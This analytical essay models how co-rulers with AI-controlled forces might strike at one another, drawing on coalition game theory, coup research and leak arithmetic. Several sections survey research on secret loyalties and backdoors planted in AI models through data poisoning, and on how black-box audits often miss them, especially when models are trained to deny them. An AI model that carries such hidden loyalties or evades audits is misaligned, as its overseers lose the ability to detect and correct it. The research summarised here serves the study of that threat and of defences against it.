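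Suppose only one of two rulers has ten backups, and his rival can destroy them all with probability 0.38. The rival has a single system, which a strike disables with probability 0.8. The protected ruler then wins 80% of the time if he strikes first and 62% of the time if he is struck. After subtracting the 0.2 he loses by striking, a strike is worth 0.6 to him, so he will no longer accept an even split. The rival can expect only 0.18 from striking, so a bargain is still possible, but he would have to settle for less than half. If the rival sees the backups being built, his best chance of winning is to strike before they are ready.

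Co-rulers could reduce this problem by choosing defenses that can't travel. Fixed guns and sealed doors are much less useful in an attack than a squadron of drones, and by Kallenborn's reasoning they should also be cheaper. This works best when the rulers live and work apart, because in a shared building a fixed gun that covers one ruler's door may also cover his neighbor's.

### Who built the guard

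Few ministers could train their own AI, so most would rely on a machine guard that someone else built. That guard might have one of the secret loyalties described earlier, which could turn all of it against the minister at once.

Inspection helps only if the inspectors have enough access. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. A ruler who buys a finished product can also only query it, unless his supplier opens its records.

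Davidson and colleagues also propose taking a digital fingerprint of a model right after training, keeping copies in several places and checking regularly that nothing has changed. These checks would detect a rival's later tampering with the guard, but not anything the maker put in before the fingerprint was taken. Finnveden and colleagues would often reset AI systems to a state known to be safe and give important tasks to several systems at once. The resets also depend on someone having established that the original state was safe.

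Human guards are easier to corrupt than machines, but a rival usually has to corrupt them one at a time, and any of them may report the offer. Copies of one model may all fail together because they share the same flaws. Keeping some people on duty beside the machines would make such a failure less likely to be fatal, but those people could be bribed.

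## The case that the other rulers decide the outcome

Guards and backups help decide whether a ruler survives the first hour of an attack, but what happens after that depends largely on the other rulers. In a coalition with more than a few members, most are neither the attacker nor the target, and each commands forces that could finish the fight or reverse its course.

When Lenin died in 1924, the seven members of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's leading committee, formally shared power. Stalin allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev to keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. In 1925 and 1926 he joined with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to force Zinoviev and Kamenev out of the leadership, and Trotsky did not intervene. Trotsky fell next, and then Stalin turned on the three men who had helped him. Polborn and Polborn (*Power Consolidation*, 2025) point out that no one was strong enough at the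 start to push all the others aside. Stalin needed partners at each step, and they could have refused.

### Why a weaker partner refuses

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008, 2009) explain how such refusals can keep the peace. In their model, each ruler has a known amount of power, and any group with more power than everyone outside it combined can be sure of removing them. The winners may then split again. Rulers cannot make binding promises to spare their partners, so before joining an attack, each one works out what will happen to him in the next round.

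Suppose three rulers have powers of 5, 4 and 3. Any two can remove the third, but the weaker of the two would then be alone with a stronger ruler who could remove him too. In every possible pair, the weaker ruler doesn't trust the stronger one to spare him, so he refuses, and all three survive.

Polborn and Polborn describe a case with four rulers, whose powers are 20, 11, 7 and 3. The strongest has less power than the other three combined. If he removed any one of them with a partner's help, he would outweigh everyone left, including the partner, so nobody will help him. The other three could remove him by 21 to 20, but the ruler with 11 would then outweigh the 7 and the 3 combined, so those two won't join. The coalition of all four therefore holds.

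A small transfer of forces can change the outcome. Suppose the ruler with 11 gives one unit to the weakest, which makes the powers 20, 10, 7 and 4. The three weaker rulers still have 21 between them, but once the strongest is gone, none of them could dominate the other two, because even the ruler with 10 would face a combined 11. All three can now safely attack, and the ruler with 20 falls. Polborn and Polborn mention a related idea from Fan (2019), in whose model rulers can destroy some of their own power to give partners a reason to trust them. Passing control of a few drone units to another ruler could be much quicker than moving a regiment, so an arrangement among rulers with machine forces might stop being stable within a day.

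Egorov and Sonin, two of the same economists, still treat this kind of breakdown as a central danger. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026) lists the collapse of a regime's support coalition as an internal threat, alongside palace coups.

### When the stronger side can lose

Few real fights are certain. Polborn and Polborn keep the structure of the older model but let the weaker side win sometimes. If the attackers' combined power is *a* and the defenders' is *d*, the attackers win with probability

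*a*ᵅ / (*a*ᵅ + *d*ᵅ).

α measures how reliably the stronger side wins. If one side is twice as strong, it wins with probability 0.59 when α is 0.5, 0.67 when α is 1, 0.80 when α is 2 and more than 0.99 when α is 8. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model is the extreme case in which α is extremely large.

In peace each ruler gets a share of the benefits equal to his share of power, but in a fight whoever is left at the end gets everything.

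If two rulers hold 0.6 and 0.4 and α is 2, the stronger wins a fight with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. That is more than the 0.6 he has, so he attacks. If α is 0.5, the weaker wins with probability 0.45, which is more than the 0.4 he has, so he attacks instead. Polborn and Polborn prove that this holds generally. The stronger of two rulers gains by fighting when α is above 1, the weaker gains when it is below 1, and both are indifferent when it is exactly 1. Two equal rulers are indifferent at any α, since each wins half the time.

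The formula has no first-strike advantage. Each side has the same chance of winning whoever starts the fight, so α only measures how much superiority is worth. Polborn and Polborn do not add an advantage for the defense, but a simple way to do so is to multiply the attacker's strength by 0.8. When α is 2, the stronger ruler then attacks with a strength of 0.48 instead of 0.6, his chance of winning falls to 0.59, and peace just holds.

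| α | Stronger ruler attacks | Same, strength × 0.8 | Weaker ruler attacks | Same, strength × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The stronger ruler gains by attacking if his chance of winning is above 0.60, and the weaker ruler if his is above 0.40. The modest defense advantage lets peace hold for any α between about 0.65 and 2.2, rather than only at exactly 1, but it can't deter a much stronger ruler when the stronger side nearly always wins.

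An offensive advantage does comparable harm. If attacking multiplies a ruler's strength by 1.25 and α is 2, the stronger ruler wins 78% of the time when he attacks, and the weaker wins 41% of the time when he does. Both would gain by attacking first, like Fearon's gunslingers.

### Three rulers

In Polborn and Polborn's model with three rulers, a ruler can attack another alone or agree with a second to attack the third. If one attacks alone, the ruler who was not attacked can join either side or stay out.

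When α is below 1, the weakest ruler always wants to fight the other two. If the rulers' powers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and α is 0.5, he has a 0.26 chance of winning a three-way fight, compared with his 0.2 in peace. When α is above 1 and one ruler holds more than half the power, that ruler attacks both of the others, who unite against him and usually lose.

When α is above 1 and nobody holds more than half of the total, the strongest ruler never wants to fight the other two together, so the danger comes from alliances. Three equal rulers are unstable because two of them gain by attacking the third. If α is 2, the two allies win with probability 0.8 and then fight each other at even odds, so each can expect 0.4 of the total instead of a third. They attack together although both know that one will kill the other afterwards. In the older model, a partner who was even slightly weaker would have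 refused to join because he was certain to lose the last fight, but once luck plays a part he has nearly a 50% chance.

Unequal rulers can hold each other in check, at least for some values of α. If their powers are 0.49, 0.27 and 0.24 and α is 1.2, no attack would benefit every ruler whose help it needs. For example, the weakest could join the middle ruler against the strongest, but he would expect to end up with 0.238, slightly less than the 0.24 he already has.

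If α rises to 3, the same three rulers go to war. The weakest still prefers peace to an alliance, since joining the middle ruler is worth only 0.22 to him. But if the middle ruler attacks the strongest without asking, the winner will attack the weakest next. Sitting out is then worth 0.15 to the weakest and joining the attack 0.22, so he joins. The middle ruler foresees this and attacks, because he expects 0.31 instead of the 0.27 he has in peace. Polborn and Polborn suggest that the First World War might have started in a similar way, with Serbia and Austria drawing in Russia and Germany, which were less keen to start a war but would fight once one began.

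They also show that the third ruler never joins the stronger side, because he would risk dying to help the man he least wants to face. He either helps the weaker side or stays out. In 36 BC Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus shared power in Rome, and Lepidus was clearly the weakest. Octavian removed him, Antony did not intervene, and Octavian then defeated Antony. On their account, this tends to happen when the top two are closely matched and much stronger than the third.

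Polborn and Polborn conclude that stable trios are rare. They find none when α is below 1 and practically none when it is above 20. Between those values, peace is most likely when the two weaker rulers together are barely stronger than the strongest. A distribution of strength that is stable when α is 1.2 is not stable when it is 3.

They may even overstate how often peace is stable. They class powers of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 as stable when α is 2.2, but their own formula suggests that the strongest ruler should attack. He beats the middle ruler with probability 0.62 and the weakest with probability 0.97, so fighting them one after the other is worth 0.60 to him, well above his 0.5. The weakest would not interfere, because his chance of winning is about 0.03 if he sits out and 0.02 if he helps the middle ruler. This supports their general conclusion that peace is rare, but it makes the exact boundaries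 they draw less reliable.

Nobody knows what α would be for machine forces. If the number of drones largely determines who wins, α could be high, and a middling ruler could compel his weaker colleague to act. If one software flaw can disable a large army, strength would matter less and α would be lower, which gives the weakest ruler the motive to strike.

### Costs, surprise and captured machines

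The main version of the model assumes that fighting costs nothing, which biases it toward war. In the pair with 0.6 and 0.4, the stronger ruler gains only 0.09 by attacking when α is 2, so any higher cost, such as the 0.2 that each side bore in the earlier examples, would stop him. The model also leaves out any dislike of gambling, which Polborn and Polborn expect would favor peace, as it did in Fearon's arithmetic.

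The destruction caused by fighting can also make a group of three rulers more dangerous for the weakest. Polborn and Polborn return to the rulers with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and let each fight destroy a fraction of the prize equal to the weaker side's chance of winning. A fight between the two strong rulers would destroy 38 percent of the prize, so neither wants one. A fight between the strongest and the weakest destroys only 3 percent. The strongest therefore attacks the weakest, and the middle ruler stays out because he knows that a fight with him would be too destructive for the strongest to want one afterwards. The strongest can expect about 0.52 and the middle ruler about 0.44, so both do better than in peace.

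The models leave out surprise. Every ruler who is attacked fights at full strength, and the third ruler always has time to choose a side. A ruler who attacked both of the others in the same minute would remove that choice, but both attacks would have to succeed.

Polborn and Polborn also keep each survivor's power fixed after a fight. They acknowledge that victory might add to a winner's resources and that casualties might reduce them, but leave both possibilities to later research. The gain could be large with machine forces if a ruler can capture a rival's machines intact. Suppose five rulers have ten drone units each, and one of them removes a rival and takes over his ten. He now has 20 units against the other three rulers' combined 30. When α is 2, those three win with probability 0.69 if they attack him together. If they wait until he has taken a second rival's units, he has 30, the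 remaining two have 20 between them, and their chance of winning drops to 0.31.

So the three should act after the first victim falls, but their incentive is weak. If they win and each has an equal chance of ending up on top, each can expect 0.23, compared with the 0.2 he holds now. Losing only 0.03 each in the fighting would cancel the gain, and all three would be tempted to hope that the striker would attack no one else. The Politburo's members behaved in much this way.

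### The three-person duel

Game theorists study a similar problem as a duel among three people, or "truel." Suppose three perfect marksmen have one bullet each and fire in a fixed order. The first does best to shoot into the air. If he kills either opponent, the survivor kills him, but once he has wasted his bullet he is no longer a threat, and the second man shoots the third. Polborn and Polborn point out that when all three are good shots, peace is fairly stable, because anyone who kills an opponent exposes himself to the remaining one. In their own model, attacking does not expose the attacker in this way.

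*Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* reports that, in earlier work on three-way duels with imperfect shots, the two strongest fire at each other and the weakest usually has the best odds unless the three differ greatly in skill. Suppose the three hit with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and all fire at once, each at his more dangerous opponent. After one exchange, the weakest is certain to be alive, while each of the others has a 0.1 chance. Amengual and Toral (2006), in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, review several versions of the game and also find that the best marksman need not have the best chance.

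A ruler who attacks one co-ruler may leave himself exposed to the others. Drones sent against one minister can't guard their owner from another, and a swarm that destroys itself on impact can't be used again. But a ruler whose machines can strike and return in ten minutes, or whose weapon is reusable software, is exposed only briefly, so he would have less reason to hold back than the gunmen in a three-way duel.

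### Coups as contests over who is expected to win

These models assume that everyone knows how strong each side is. In a real coup hardly anyone does, and the political scientist Naunihal Singh centers his book *Seizing Power* (2014) on that uncertainty. He calls a coup a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the views that it is a battle, which the stronger force wins, or a kind of election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

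An officer who hears that a coup has begun wants above all to avoid being on the losing side, so he tries to guess what other officers will do while they try to guess what he will do. A side that convinces them it has already won may therefore win, because they will join it. This is why plotters try to seize the radio station. Singh argues that they should announce that they have already won and not spend airtime justifying their cause. A review of his book in Australian Outlook says he calls this tactic "making a fact."

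His evidence comes from a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and from long interviews in Ghana. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). They considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and sided with the likely winner.

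Singh's best case is the failed Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's camp convinced the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on the parliament. In a 2016 interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh credited the defeat of Spain's 1981 coup to one television broadcast, in which King Juan Carlos opposed the coup while wearing his military uniform.

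Success also rises with the plotters' rank. Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, gives Singh's figures: almost 70 percent of attempts led by generals succeeded, just over 40 percent of those led by majors and colonels, and under 30 percent of those from the lowest ranks. Singh argues that senior officers succeed more often because they can shape what everyone else believes. But generals can also give orders that the officers below them carry out as usual, so the figures fit more than one theory. Co-rulers are at the top of the hierarchy, so the figure for generals is the closest to their case, though few of the leaders those generals overthrew would have had equal forces of their own.

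Critics think Singh gives too much weight to messaging. Orbach objects that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that starting in 1950 leaves out important earlier coups. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators kept assuring fellow officers that the army was with them, but nobody believed it once it was clear that Hitler had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, the army's leaders were divided over a rebellion until the emperor ordered them to crush it, and after that no one with influence could support it. In both cases, officers' beliefs about who had the right to command limited which outcomes they would accept as likely. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz discusses a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh counts in favor of his theory. Mid-level officers loyal to the government ended it by arresting the plotters, which looks to her more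 like loyalty than messaging.

Singh and Orbach also explain the failure of the Turkish coup attempt of July 2016 differently. The rebels seized a major television station and announced that they were in charge, as Singh would have advised, but they lost. Singh blames the broadcast, in which a newsreader read out an anonymous statement, so no general showed his face and staked his life on the result. Orbach puts more weight on the crowds that surrounded the tanks and on President Erdoğan being alive and able to speak to the country through an aide's phone. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that a ruler who can still be seen giving orders is very hard to declare beaten.

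### Whether machines leave anyone to persuade

Singh's theory depends on people who are still undecided. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes Singh's definition of a coup attempt, which must involve "some portion of the state military, police, or security forces." An attack by one ruler's drones on another ruler would probably meet that definition, but no commander in the field would have chosen a side. A drone does not choose a side based on what it expects other drones to do, and if it obeys only the holder of a key, a broadcast cannot change its side.

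That shifts the uncertainty to the rulers themselves. Suppose one of the five rulers, who have ten drone units each, kills a colleague whose machines then shut down. If the other three all oppose the striker, he has 10 units against 30, and when α is 2 his chance of winning is 0.1. If two of them side with him and one resists, the resister has 10 units against 30 and the same 0.1 chance. Each of the three therefore does best to do what he expects the other two to do, which is Singh's coordination game with three players instead of several hundred officers.

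When only three other rulers have to choose sides, they can probably agree quickly, though not necessarily in the striker's favor. They can call each other, and they have more reason than a colonel does to worry about who will be attacked next. But each ruler's decision moves a fifth of the country's forces at once, so one frightened ruler can change the outcome. The rulers could reduce this uncertainty beforehand by agreeing to treat an attack on any of them as an attack on all. Nothing would enforce the pact, but each ruler would know what to expect from the others.

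Machines could also make bluffing harder. Yeltsin's camp succeeded partly because the plotters couldn't tell which units would obey them. A ruler whose control screen shows every drone and its status has much less to guess about his own forces. To that extent, a fight between machine forces would look more like a battle, the model of coups that Singh rejects, and numbers and defenses would matter more.

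Fights among these rulers would also lack some of the restraint of ordinary coups. Rabinowitz reports Singh's explanation that coups are rarely bloody because officers, as they told him, did not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or fire on fellow soldiers. The losing side usually gives up or runs. A ruler who commands machines has no soldiers' lives to protect, so he may fight on longer than a general would. He still has some reason to stop, because he wants a country left to rule. The prospect of a more destructive fight might also discourage the other rulers from starting one.

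The AI-controlled forces easiest to win over may be those of a ruler who has just died. If they obey whoever the state recognizes as his successor, the striker's best move is to get himself or a friend recognized first, and the office that issues the credentials becomes as valuable as the radio station used to be in a coup. If control passes automatically to a deputy the dead man chose, the striker has to win over or defeat someone with a full set of working forces and a strong motive for revenge.

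## Whether a strike can be prepared without accomplices and stay secret

A co-ruler who hears of a plot the day before has little need of bunkers or spare drones, because he can warn the others and have the plotter arrested. People who expect AI-controlled forces to favor the first striker assume that a ruler could prepare alone without anyone hearing of it, while those who expect a protected ruler to survive usually assume that he gets some warning.

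### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose each person who knows of a plot reveals it before launch with probability 0.05, independently of the others. Ten people keep the secret with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and a hundred keep it with probability 0.006.

| People who know | Each leaks with probability 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
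| 60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.006 | under 0.001 |

Nobody has measured the 0.05 risk, and the chance of secrecy depends heavily on it. A plot of a hundred people has almost no chance of staying secret at that rate, but better than one chance in three at 0.01. If 0.05 is the risk per month, ten people who plot for six months are as likely to be exposed as sixty who plot for one. Leaks are probably not independent. Officers who have served together for years may all keep quiet, which would make a large plot safer than the table suggests.

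Some real coups look almost impossible on these figures. In February 1966, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah. If all 500 had known beforehand, each with a 0.05 chance of leaking the plan, the odds against keeping it secret would have been more than a hundred billion to one.

Davidson and colleagues cite three very small successful coups from a list by the political scientist Erica De Bruin (2020), in Gabon, Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and Ghana in 1981. In Dahomey, 60 paratroopers removed General Soglo. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings took power for the second time with a small group of soldiers. The Gabonese coup is probably that of February 1964, when soldiers arrested President Léon M'ba, because the 2019 attempt failed, as The Conversation's *The coup in Gabon surprised everyone* describes, and the successful 2023 coup came after De Bruin's list.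 French troops put M'ba back in office within about two days, so the 1964 coup is a poor example of success.

Secrecy depends on how many people know about a plot in advance. If each of them independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, a plot known to only five officers already has a 77 percent chance of reaching its launch undiscovered, but one known to sixty people has about a 5 percent chance. Most of the paratroopers in Dahomey therefore probably didn't know. A soldier whose officer orders him onto a truck at night can take part in a coup without having had time to betray it.

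Replacing soldiers with machines therefore prevents fewer leaks than the number of soldiers replaced suggests, because most of them would have learned of the plot only in its last hour. Replacing them still reduces the risk, since any of them could have warned the ruler or refused to take part. But a careful plotter has always been able to avoid most of the earlier risk by telling almost nobody.

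### Plots that never launched

Most lists of coups leave out plots that ended before launch. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a dataset at the University of Illinois, includes them. Its current version covers 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, made up of 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, labeled "thwarted conspiracies" in an older description of the data. About 24 percent of the recorded plots therefore ended before launch. A leak rate of 0.05 would produce about that share if five or six people knew of each plot.

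The true share could be quite different. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event, so its data probably omits plots that a regime punished quietly, for instance by retiring a general on health grounds, and plots that their members dropped before anyone noticed.

Researchers seem to have found nearly all the successful coups, which a country can hardly hide, but they keep finding old conspiracies, which suggests that many are still missing from the dataset. The version released in early 2024 had 1,000 events, including 443 successful coups and 205 conspiracies. Since then the number of successful coups has risen by 7 percent and the number of conspiracies by 37 percent. Of the 161 events the researchers added, 113 came from rechecking other scholars' lists, including events that those scholars had considered and discarded. The Center has also reclassified some events,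 including a Brazilian case from 2022 that it changed from an attempt to a conspiracy.

The opposite error is also possible, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify arrests. A two-source rule might not catch an invented plot, since two newspapers could repeat the same minister's statement.

Co-rulers would benefit most from knowing how each plot was discovered, but the dataset's description mentions no field for this. The dataset records how each event ended, who started it and what happened to the deposed leader. Someone could try to work out how plots were discovered from the 365-page document that lists the sources for every event. Replacing officers with machines would remove most of the warning that rulers now get if most plots failed because a recruited officer informed, but much less if security services mostly caught plotters by watching the plotters themselves.

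Secrecy until launch doesn't guarantee success either. Figures by the political scientist Patrick McGowan in The Wilson Quarterly's *King Coup* show 21 successful coups and 41 failed attempts in sub-Saharan Africa between 1985 and 2001.

### A plot against a ruler with drones

On 6 January 2026 Burkina Faso's security minister, Mahamadou Sana, said on television that the intelligence services had stopped a plot to kill Captain Ibrahim Traoré, the country's military ruler. The details are the government's claims. Sana accused Paul-Henri Damiba, whom Traoré overthrew in September 2022, of planning it. By his account, reported in TRT Afrika's *Burkina Faso foils coup plot against President Traore* (2026), the plotters meant to kill Traoré late on Saturday 3 January, kill other officials, disable a drone base and make way for foreign ground troops. Soldiers in the plot, he said, were to recruit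 other soldiers and form cells. News Central's *Burkina Faso Foils Plot to Kill Traoré* adds that the plotters wanted to disable the drone base to delay any outside military response.

"Our intelligence services intercepted this operation in the final hours," Sana said, according to BBC reporting carried in Eye Radio's *Plot to kill Burkina Faso leader thwarted, says junta* (2026). He said investigators had a video of the plotters discussing the plan and promised to release filmed confessions. He offered no evidence for at least one of his claims, and News Central reported no response from Damiba.

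There are good reasons for doubt. Africanews (2026) calls this the latest in a series of claimed attempts against Traoré. In September 2024 the same minister described a three-stage plot that also included an attack on a drone base. ABC News' *Burkina Faso's ruling junta claims foiling an attempt to destabilize the country* noted that he gave no evidence and that nobody could independently verify his account. A junta gains from announcing that it has defeated its enemies, and confessions from prisoners prove little. The drone base may appear in both stories because it is a real weak point, or because the government reused a story that had worked.

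If the account is broadly true, the plot was of the kind likely to leak by the earlier arithmetic, since recruits recruited others and, according to Sana, $125,000 came from Ivory Coast. Yet the government says it stepped in only in the last hours. By that Saturday, posts about a plot were already bringing people into the streets to defend Traoré. Even a few hours of warning is long compared with the few minutes of decision time in the earlier examples. The drones also gave the plotters more to do, because they had to deal with the base as well as Traoré.

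### Who still knows when machines do the work

A ruler who plans to strike with machines has to make sure they will carry out the attack, and that may take very few people. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, gives an example. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. The report also cites Anthropic researchers who found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes.

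Those were language models, and a guard robot may be harder to tamper with. But a ruler might need only a crude trigger that makes a colleague's guards stand still at the right moment. A model that worked out for itself how best to serve a hidden master would be more useful to him, but Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness for that.

People the plotter never recruited can also expose him. A mechanic may notice that patrol drones have come back from the wrong district, or a supplier may wonder about an unusual order. Suppose such a person has a 0.1 chance of noticing something and, having noticed, a 0.5 chance of telling someone who can act on it. The chance of exposure through that person is then 0.05, the same as for an accomplice in the table. The accomplice knows far more, but he would share the punishment, whereas the mechanic has little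 reason to keep quiet. If a mechanic, a supplier, an engineer and a record keeper each pose that risk, the plot stays secret with probability 0.81, compared with 0.60 for ten accomplices.

Davidson and colleagues expect that AI could eventually develop weapons. If it did, a ruler would not need an engineer as an accomplice, and perhaps not a supplier either, but a mechanic would be harder to replace.

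Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can secretly alter, strict limits on who can access a model in training, and programs to catch insiders. But logs help expose a plot only if someone other than the plotter reads them, and a ruler's own staff would normally keep the logs of his machines. Co-rulers could agree to share their logs. Each would then see the orders his colleagues gave, but also where their guards stood and when they changed shifts, which would help him plan an attack. Sharing the records of software changes and long flights, but not of guard positions, would reduce this problem.

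If a plotter has no human accomplices, his plan can leak only through his machines. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to adopt rules under which their systems refuse to help with coups or to insert secret loyalties. A plotter who doesn't know whether his machines would obey has to find out, and Davidson and colleagues note that a reliable way to tell would make a coup much less risky for him. But a machine's refusal protects the target less than an officer's does, because the officer still knows about the plot and can warn others. If only the plotter sees the machine refuse, he can retrain it or buy another.

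A strike would be harder to keep secret if the machines could report it to someone outside. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, but their answers still vary from one occasion to the next. If a model reported a plot one time in a thousand, and the ruler had to involve it a thousand separate times, the probability that it would report him at least once would be 0.63. He could avoid this by cutting the machines off from outside contact, but he would then have to explain why, at least to whoever maintained the network.

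### Whether audits find hidden loyalties

If a ruler plants a secret loyalty in a colleague's AI guard, the colleague can audit the guard for it. Researchers have begun to measure how well such audits work by deliberately training hidden behavior into models and then trying to find it.

Lamerton and Roger, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), trained small language models in three sizes to encourage extreme acts only when a user already held extreme views and the acts would help one particular politician. The models showed this loyalty in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to trigger it and in at most 1 percent of those involving a different politician. Auditors who could only talk to the models tried five techniques and never found the loyalty unless someone had told them whom it served, even when they knew what triggered it. Once they knew the politician's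 name, the best technique found it in 17 percent of attempts, and most techniques did much worse.

Auditors who simply asked the three main models about the loyalty found it in 10 to 17 percent of attempts. Even at 10 percent, an auditor who tried 30 times would have a 96 percent chance of finding it at least once, and the untrained models produced no false alarms on these tests. But in three further models, for which Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into a much larger amount of ordinary data, the auditors succeeded at most once in 30 attempts.

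Co-rulers have an advantage over most auditors because they have few suspects. Lamerton and Roger point out that testing every combination of possible master and trigger would be too expensive in general. A minister in a ruling coalition of five has only four colleagues and a supplier to suspect, so he can test for each of them by name. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a hackathon project from July 2026, used a similar test. The model denied any hidden loyalty when asked, but it treated one company more leniently in scenarios that were identical except for the company's name. A minister could run the same test with his colleagues' names, though a result from one small model is weak evidence that it would work.

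*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret loyalty, and to deny it. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of its runs. With the best added tool, which tries many varied prompts at once, it succeeded in 58 percent. The scoring was generous, since the auditor had ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

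The results also depended heavily on how the researchers hid the behavior. When they taught it through documents describing the model, the best tool found it more than 80 percent of the time. When they taught it through example conversations and then trained the model harder against confessing, the gains from the best tools largely disappeared. A real plotter would presumably choose the harder version. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that how a behavior is planted affects how easily researchers can read it from a model's internal workings, and that no simple ranking of methods holds across models and techniques. Success rates from tests like these may therefore be a poor guide to the chance of detecting hidden behavior in a guard that an enemy built with care.

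The most encouraging recent result comes from tools that examine those internal workings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it is lying. Researchers asked eight models with planted goals whether they had any. On five of them, the probes rated a false denial as more likely to be a lie than an honest one between 90 and 99.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On the worst, they did so 63 percent of the time. The result is more impressive because the researchers had trained the probes on other kinds of falsehood. But a minister who can only query his guards' software could not use the probes.

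In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent at Anthropic caught all three models that colleagues had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This was an easy test, and the paper stresses that nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal themselves.

Another approach is to check the data that trained a model, which found evidence even where conversation with the model failed. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate how worrying 100 random transcripts from each training set looked. Where an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven transcripts with the worst rating were planted. Where about 3 percent was harmful, one of the three worst-rated transcripts was planted. One suspicious transcript is enough to start an inquiry, but they warn that a skilled attacker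 could write data that looks innocent.

The auditor's tools can be compromised too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, several researchers' summary of their 2026 paper, cites a result in which 32 planted examples were enough to put a hidden weakness into a safety filter. It advises governments to get their testing tools from someone other than the AI's maker. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* argues that a government has every incentive to catch AI that favors its developer or a foreign power. A security chief who audits the whole coalition's machines has the same incentive to catch machines loyal to a supplier, but none to report machines loyal to himself, so each ruler would want his own auditor.

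### How much warning remains

Suppose a strike that nobody discovers beforehand succeeds with probability 0.8, and a ruler whose plot leaks loses everything. As in the earlier examples, he needs a 0.7 chance of success for a strike on his colleague to be worthwhile. If ten other people know and each independently leaks with probability 0.05, his overall chance is 0.48, and he does not strike. If nobody else knows, it is 0.8, and he strikes. With two others it is 0.72 and with three it is 0.69, so in this example he is deterred once three other people know.

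An audit can expose a plot even if the ruler behind it tells no one. Suppose the plan depends on a loyalty planted in the target's guard. If the target's audit finds it 35.5 percent of the time, as the plain auditor in AuditBench did, the plot stays hidden with probability 0.645, about the same as if eight or nine such accomplices knew of it and might leak. The real detection rate is probably lower, because the plotter could test the planted loyalty against the same published tools until it passed.

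An audit by the target would not help against machines that the attacker openly owns, because everyone already knows whom they obey and the only secret is the order he will give. Any warning before launch would have to come from mechanics, suppliers and whoever can see the logs. A ruler who prepares in days instead of months also gives them less time to notice. If each person has a 0.05 probability of leaking each month, ten people who plot for six months keep the secret with probability 0.05, while three who need only one month keep it with probability 0.86. Acting quickly with few people could therefore remove most of the warning that a large, slow plot gives, but much less of the warning that a coup by five careful officers gives.

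The rulers could restore some human witnesses by agreeing that outside crews, some of them chosen by colleagues, will service every ruler's machines. The crews would see less than an accomplice would, and a ruler might fear that they were spying for the colleagues who chose them. But he would know that outside crews were servicing his colleagues' machines too.

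## Whether drones and robots can reach a guarded ruler

A plotter who keeps his plan secret until launch must still get his machines to a ruler who has guards, walls and perhaps jammers, and who may not be where the plotter expects. The evidence on whether machines can reach such a ruler comes from assassination attempts, drones that flew at or near leaders, and military operations to kill or capture enemy leaders.

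### How often assassins succeed

For *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected the reported attempts to kill national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Attackers killed the leader in 59 of 298 attempts, about 20 percent. In 251 of the attempts the attacker used a weapon, and about 24 percent of those succeeded.

Jones and Olken mainly wanted to know how a leader's death changes a country. They couldn't simply compare countries whose leaders had been assassinated with other countries, because people are more likely to attack a leader where things are already going badly. So they compared successful attempts with failed ones, reasoning that whether a bullet kills a leader or narrowly misses is largely luck.

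A co-ruler would need much better odds than these, since a strike in the earlier examples was worthwhile only if its chance of success was at least 0.7. A strike with a 0.24 chance would be worth 0.04 to him, compared with the 0.5 he already has.

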